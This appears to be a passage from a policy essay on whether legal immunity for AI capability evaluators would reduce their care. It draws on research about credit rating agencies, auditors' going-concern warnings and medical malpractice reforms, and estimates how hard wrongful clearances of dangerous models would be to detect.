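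Dimitrov and colleagues cite a more encouraging earlier study by Mei Cheng and Monica Neamtiu, which found that ratings became more accurate and timely after 2002, when investors and regulators were criticizing the agencies and Congress passed a law on corporate fraud. That law did not raise the agencies' liability as Dodd-Frank later did, so pressure from regulators may improve ratings in a way that the threat of lawsuits does not.

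False warnings also cause harm. Arthur and Rabarison's *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (2021) estimates that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the act than similar companies without ratings. AI developers might likewise hold back safe models if they expected more false warnings from evaluators.

If an evaluator wrongly flagged 10% of safe models and the odds of a false alarm rose 1.84 times, it would wrongly flag about 17%. If each false alarm cost the developer $208 million, the earlier estimate for a 45-day suspension, the extra alarms would cost roughly $14.5 million per evaluation of a safe model. That is less than the $20 million in expected harm that the retest in the previous section would prevent. Liability could therefore be worth its cost if it got evaluators to run the retest, but not if it only made them more pessimistic.

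### Auditors gave fewer warnings when liability fell

Missed problems are easier to count in auditing. An auditor that doubts whether a company can stay in business for another year must include a "going concern" warning in its report. If the company goes bankrupt soon afterward, anyone can check whether the auditor warned investors.

Congress reduced auditors' legal exposure in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Until then, an auditor that shared responsibility for a fraud could owe investors their entire loss. The act generally limited an auditor to its own share of the loss unless it had knowingly broken the law. Investors also had to allege specific facts that strongly suggested fraud, and they usually could not demand evidence through discovery until the judge had ruled on a motion to dismiss. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar pause in discovery.

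In 2001 Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan compared companies that went bankrupt before and after the 1995 act and found that auditors were less likely to have warned investors once it was in force. This is about as close as the research comes to measuring wrongful clearances, and it supports the objection to immunity. But the act covered every public company's auditor, so there was again no unaffected group to compare against. The booming economy of the late 1990s may also have made auditors more optimistic. The Supreme Court had also reduced auditors' liability in 1994 by ruling that investors could not sue people who merely aided a fraud.

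States differ on whether people other than the client can sue an auditor for negligence. In 2016 Divya Anantharaman, Jeffrey Pittman and Nader Wans found that auditors were more likely to give going-concern warnings to struggling companies in states where they faced more liability. Other differences between states could have affected the result, and some of the extra warnings may have been false alarms, but the finding is consistent with the research on the 1995 act.

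In Britain, by contrast, Clive Lennox and Bing Li reported no evidence in 2012 that audit quality fell after firms became limited liability partnerships, which generally protect a partner's personal assets from claims over a colleague's mistakes. However, the firms were still liable and could still lose clients. The result suggests that lawmakers could protect an evaluator's individual scientists with little loss in the quality of evaluations if the organization remained accountable.

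Liability would probably influence a capability evaluator less than it influences a financial auditor, because the evaluator has few agreed rules to follow and a plaintiff would have more trouble proving that it made a mistake.

### Doctors who could not be sued ordered fewer tests

The U.S. military's health system comes closest to an experiment with immunity. During the years researchers studied, active-duty patients could not sue over careless treatment by military doctors at hospitals on a base. Their family members could sue over care at the same hospitals, and both groups could sue over care at civilian hospitals.

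Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate how immunity affects care. They compared active-duty patients treated on and off base, using family members and retirees to adjust for other differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also studied base hospital closures, which sent active-duty patients to places where they could sue. The records covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018).

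Both methods showed that hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatients who could not sue. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients on outcomes such as deaths and readmissions, although they did not consider this conclusive. Only about 0.5% of the inpatients died within 90 days, so a small increase in deaths could be hard to detect.

The result is surprising because a military doctor has almost no money at stake in a malpractice suit. Patients who can sue must sue the government. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, point out that a lawsuit also takes up a doctor's time, causes stress and harms their reputation, even when someone else pays. If evaluators react the same way, a nonprofit with few assets may take more care under liability than the judgment-proof problem implies.

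The 22% figure is a concern for evaluators because a retest is a kind of diagnostic test. If immunity led them to run a fifth fewer tests, the harm would depend on how useful the dropped tests were. American doctors may order many tests that add little, but evaluators often have only days or weeks with a model, so any tests they dropped would be more likely to matter.

Liability can also lead doctors to do less. In a separate study, Frakes and Gruber found that military doctors with immunity performed about 4% more caesarean sections. In MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?*, Gruber explains that doctors may treat patients less if they fear blame for what they do but not for what they fail to do. An evaluator has reason to fear both kinds of blame. Liability for wrongly clearing a model would encourage the evaluator to test more, but liability for a break-in like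 those during Irregular's evaluations could discourage it from giving a model internet access.

Even the effect on caesareans is disputed. *Regulating malpractice risk and medical decision‐making* (2025) compares births in North Carolina and Florida and estimates that North Carolina's limits on damages reduced caesareans by about 5%. A limit on damages protects doctors much less than immunity does, and civilian doctors often earn more for a caesarean, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to.

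### Did patients get hurt more often?

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that reduced liability causes injuries. It compares hospitals in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which limited noneconomic damages in malpractice cases between 2003 and 2005, with hospitals in 26 states that did not impose limits during that period.

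*The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) examined hospital records from 1999 to 2010 using 22 measures of patient safety. After limits on damages for noneconomic losses, preventable injuries and other errors rose by an estimated 16%, while malpractice payments per doctor fell by 31%. Deaths did not visibly increase.

The study is well designed because it follows the same states over time and compares them with others. But only five states changed their laws, so a few local events could distort the result. Zabinski and Black also used billing records, which miss many injuries, and acknowledged that some other change in health care could have caused the decline. They found that safety worsened gradually, which could mean that hospitals slowly put less effort into it, but could also reflect an unrelated trend.

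Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an early version for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, was somewhat surprised that limits on damages would matter so much. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, most doctors have insurance, and insurers rarely raise a doctor's premium after a claim. She also notes that fear of lawsuits may lead doctors to hide mistakes, so reducing liability could make patients safer. Hospitals may help explain the result, since many pay part of their own claims and can change staffing or training.

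Most other studies did not find such an effect. Needleman quotes a 2020 review of 37 studies by Michelle Mello and colleagues, which concluded that most found no significant association between a higher risk of malpractice liability and better care. He objects that many of the studies were too small to detect a difference, and that in all but one of those on changes to malpractice law, the estimates were consistent with worse care when liability fell. Needleman was arguing against California's limit on damages, but his statistical point is sound, because a study too small to detect a 16% change cannot show that there was none.

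Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that limits on noneconomic damages generally do not worsen patient outcomes. They list Zabinski and Black among the exceptions, along with a study that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications. They also warn that a study may find no effect because there is none or because its estimates are imprecise. A hospital association funded their review, which had not been peer reviewed when they released it in January 2026.

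Georgia, South Carolina and Texas adopted a reform that resembles an immunity with an exception for gross negligence. The change made it much harder for emergency patients to sue for ordinary carelessness. Researchers detected no change in diagnostic testing in any of the three states, and they detected a fall in charges per visit only in Georgia. They measured how much care patients received, not whether doctors missed more illnesses, so the result offers only limited reassurance. Doctors may also have given the new rule little attention. Engstrom cites evidence that they respond more to the perceived risk of a lawsuit than to the actual risk.

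What the legal standard requires may matter more than the size of the damages. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found in 2016 that raising the standard of care reduced preventable childbirth complications where care had been poor but had no detectable effect where it was already good. If evaluators respond similarly, a clear rule requiring a retest after a close score would improve the weakest evaluators most.

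### Did less liability attract more doctors?

Supporters of a safe harbor predict that liability will drive evaluators away from the riskiest models. Research on doctors gives this prediction some support. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that several studies found more doctors in states that limited damages, although others found no change. One study found that the number of doctors rose in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits but not in those with a low risk, as one would expect if liability was the reason. Another found no overall increase but more doctors in rural areas, where they are often scarce.

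These results concern doctors, who number in the hundreds of thousands and most of whom can buy insurance. Only a few organizations evaluate AI capabilities, and their insurance may exclude catastrophic harm, so liability could keep out a larger share of evaluators than of doctors. But the limits that attracted doctors still let patients recover their medical costs and lost earnings, so the research does not show that full immunity is necessary.

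### What the studies cannot show about catastrophes

Studies of doctors and auditors conflict partly because they measured different things. Auditors gave fewer warnings when their liability fell, and doctors ordered fewer tests, but only some studies of doctors found more injuries. On car accidents, Engstrom notes that some researchers found more traffic deaths after New Zealand and Quebec largely replaced lawsuits with automatic compensation, while others found no effect from similar changes in the United States. The subtitle of van Rooij and Brownlee's *Does Tort Deter?* (2021) calls the evidence on whether liability prevents harmful behavior "inconclusive."

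More research on AI evaluators may not settle the question for a long time. Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, and five developers each received two assessments a year, all favorable. Suppose also that immunity raised the rate of wrongful clearances from 1% to 3%, the difference the retest made in the earlier example. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 760 clearances with immunity and 760 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At ten a year, that would take 76 years under each rule. They would also need to know which clearances were wrong, and attackers would never test most of them.

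A smaller effect would be almost impossible to see. If immunity raised wrongful clearances by 16%, the same proportion by which injuries rose in Zabinski and Black's study, the rate would go from 1% to 1.16%. Researchers would need about 65,000 clearances under each rule to detect the difference.

Studies of frequent, small harms may also be a poor guide to rare, large ones. After limits on damages, hospital injuries rose but deaths did not visibly rise, perhaps because doctors stay careful when they know a mistake could kill someone. Evaluators may also stay careful when they test AI models for biological weapons capabilities, but unlike doctors, they can't see who is in danger, and the harm will probably never happen.

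Evaluators' mistakes may also occur together. Before 2008, rating agencies relied on similar assumptions about house prices when they gave high ratings to thousands of mortgage-backed securities, so the ratings failed at the same time. If three evaluators used the same obsolete biology test, they could all clear the same kind of dangerous model. A good record on many earlier evaluations would therefore be weak evidence about the risk from the next one.
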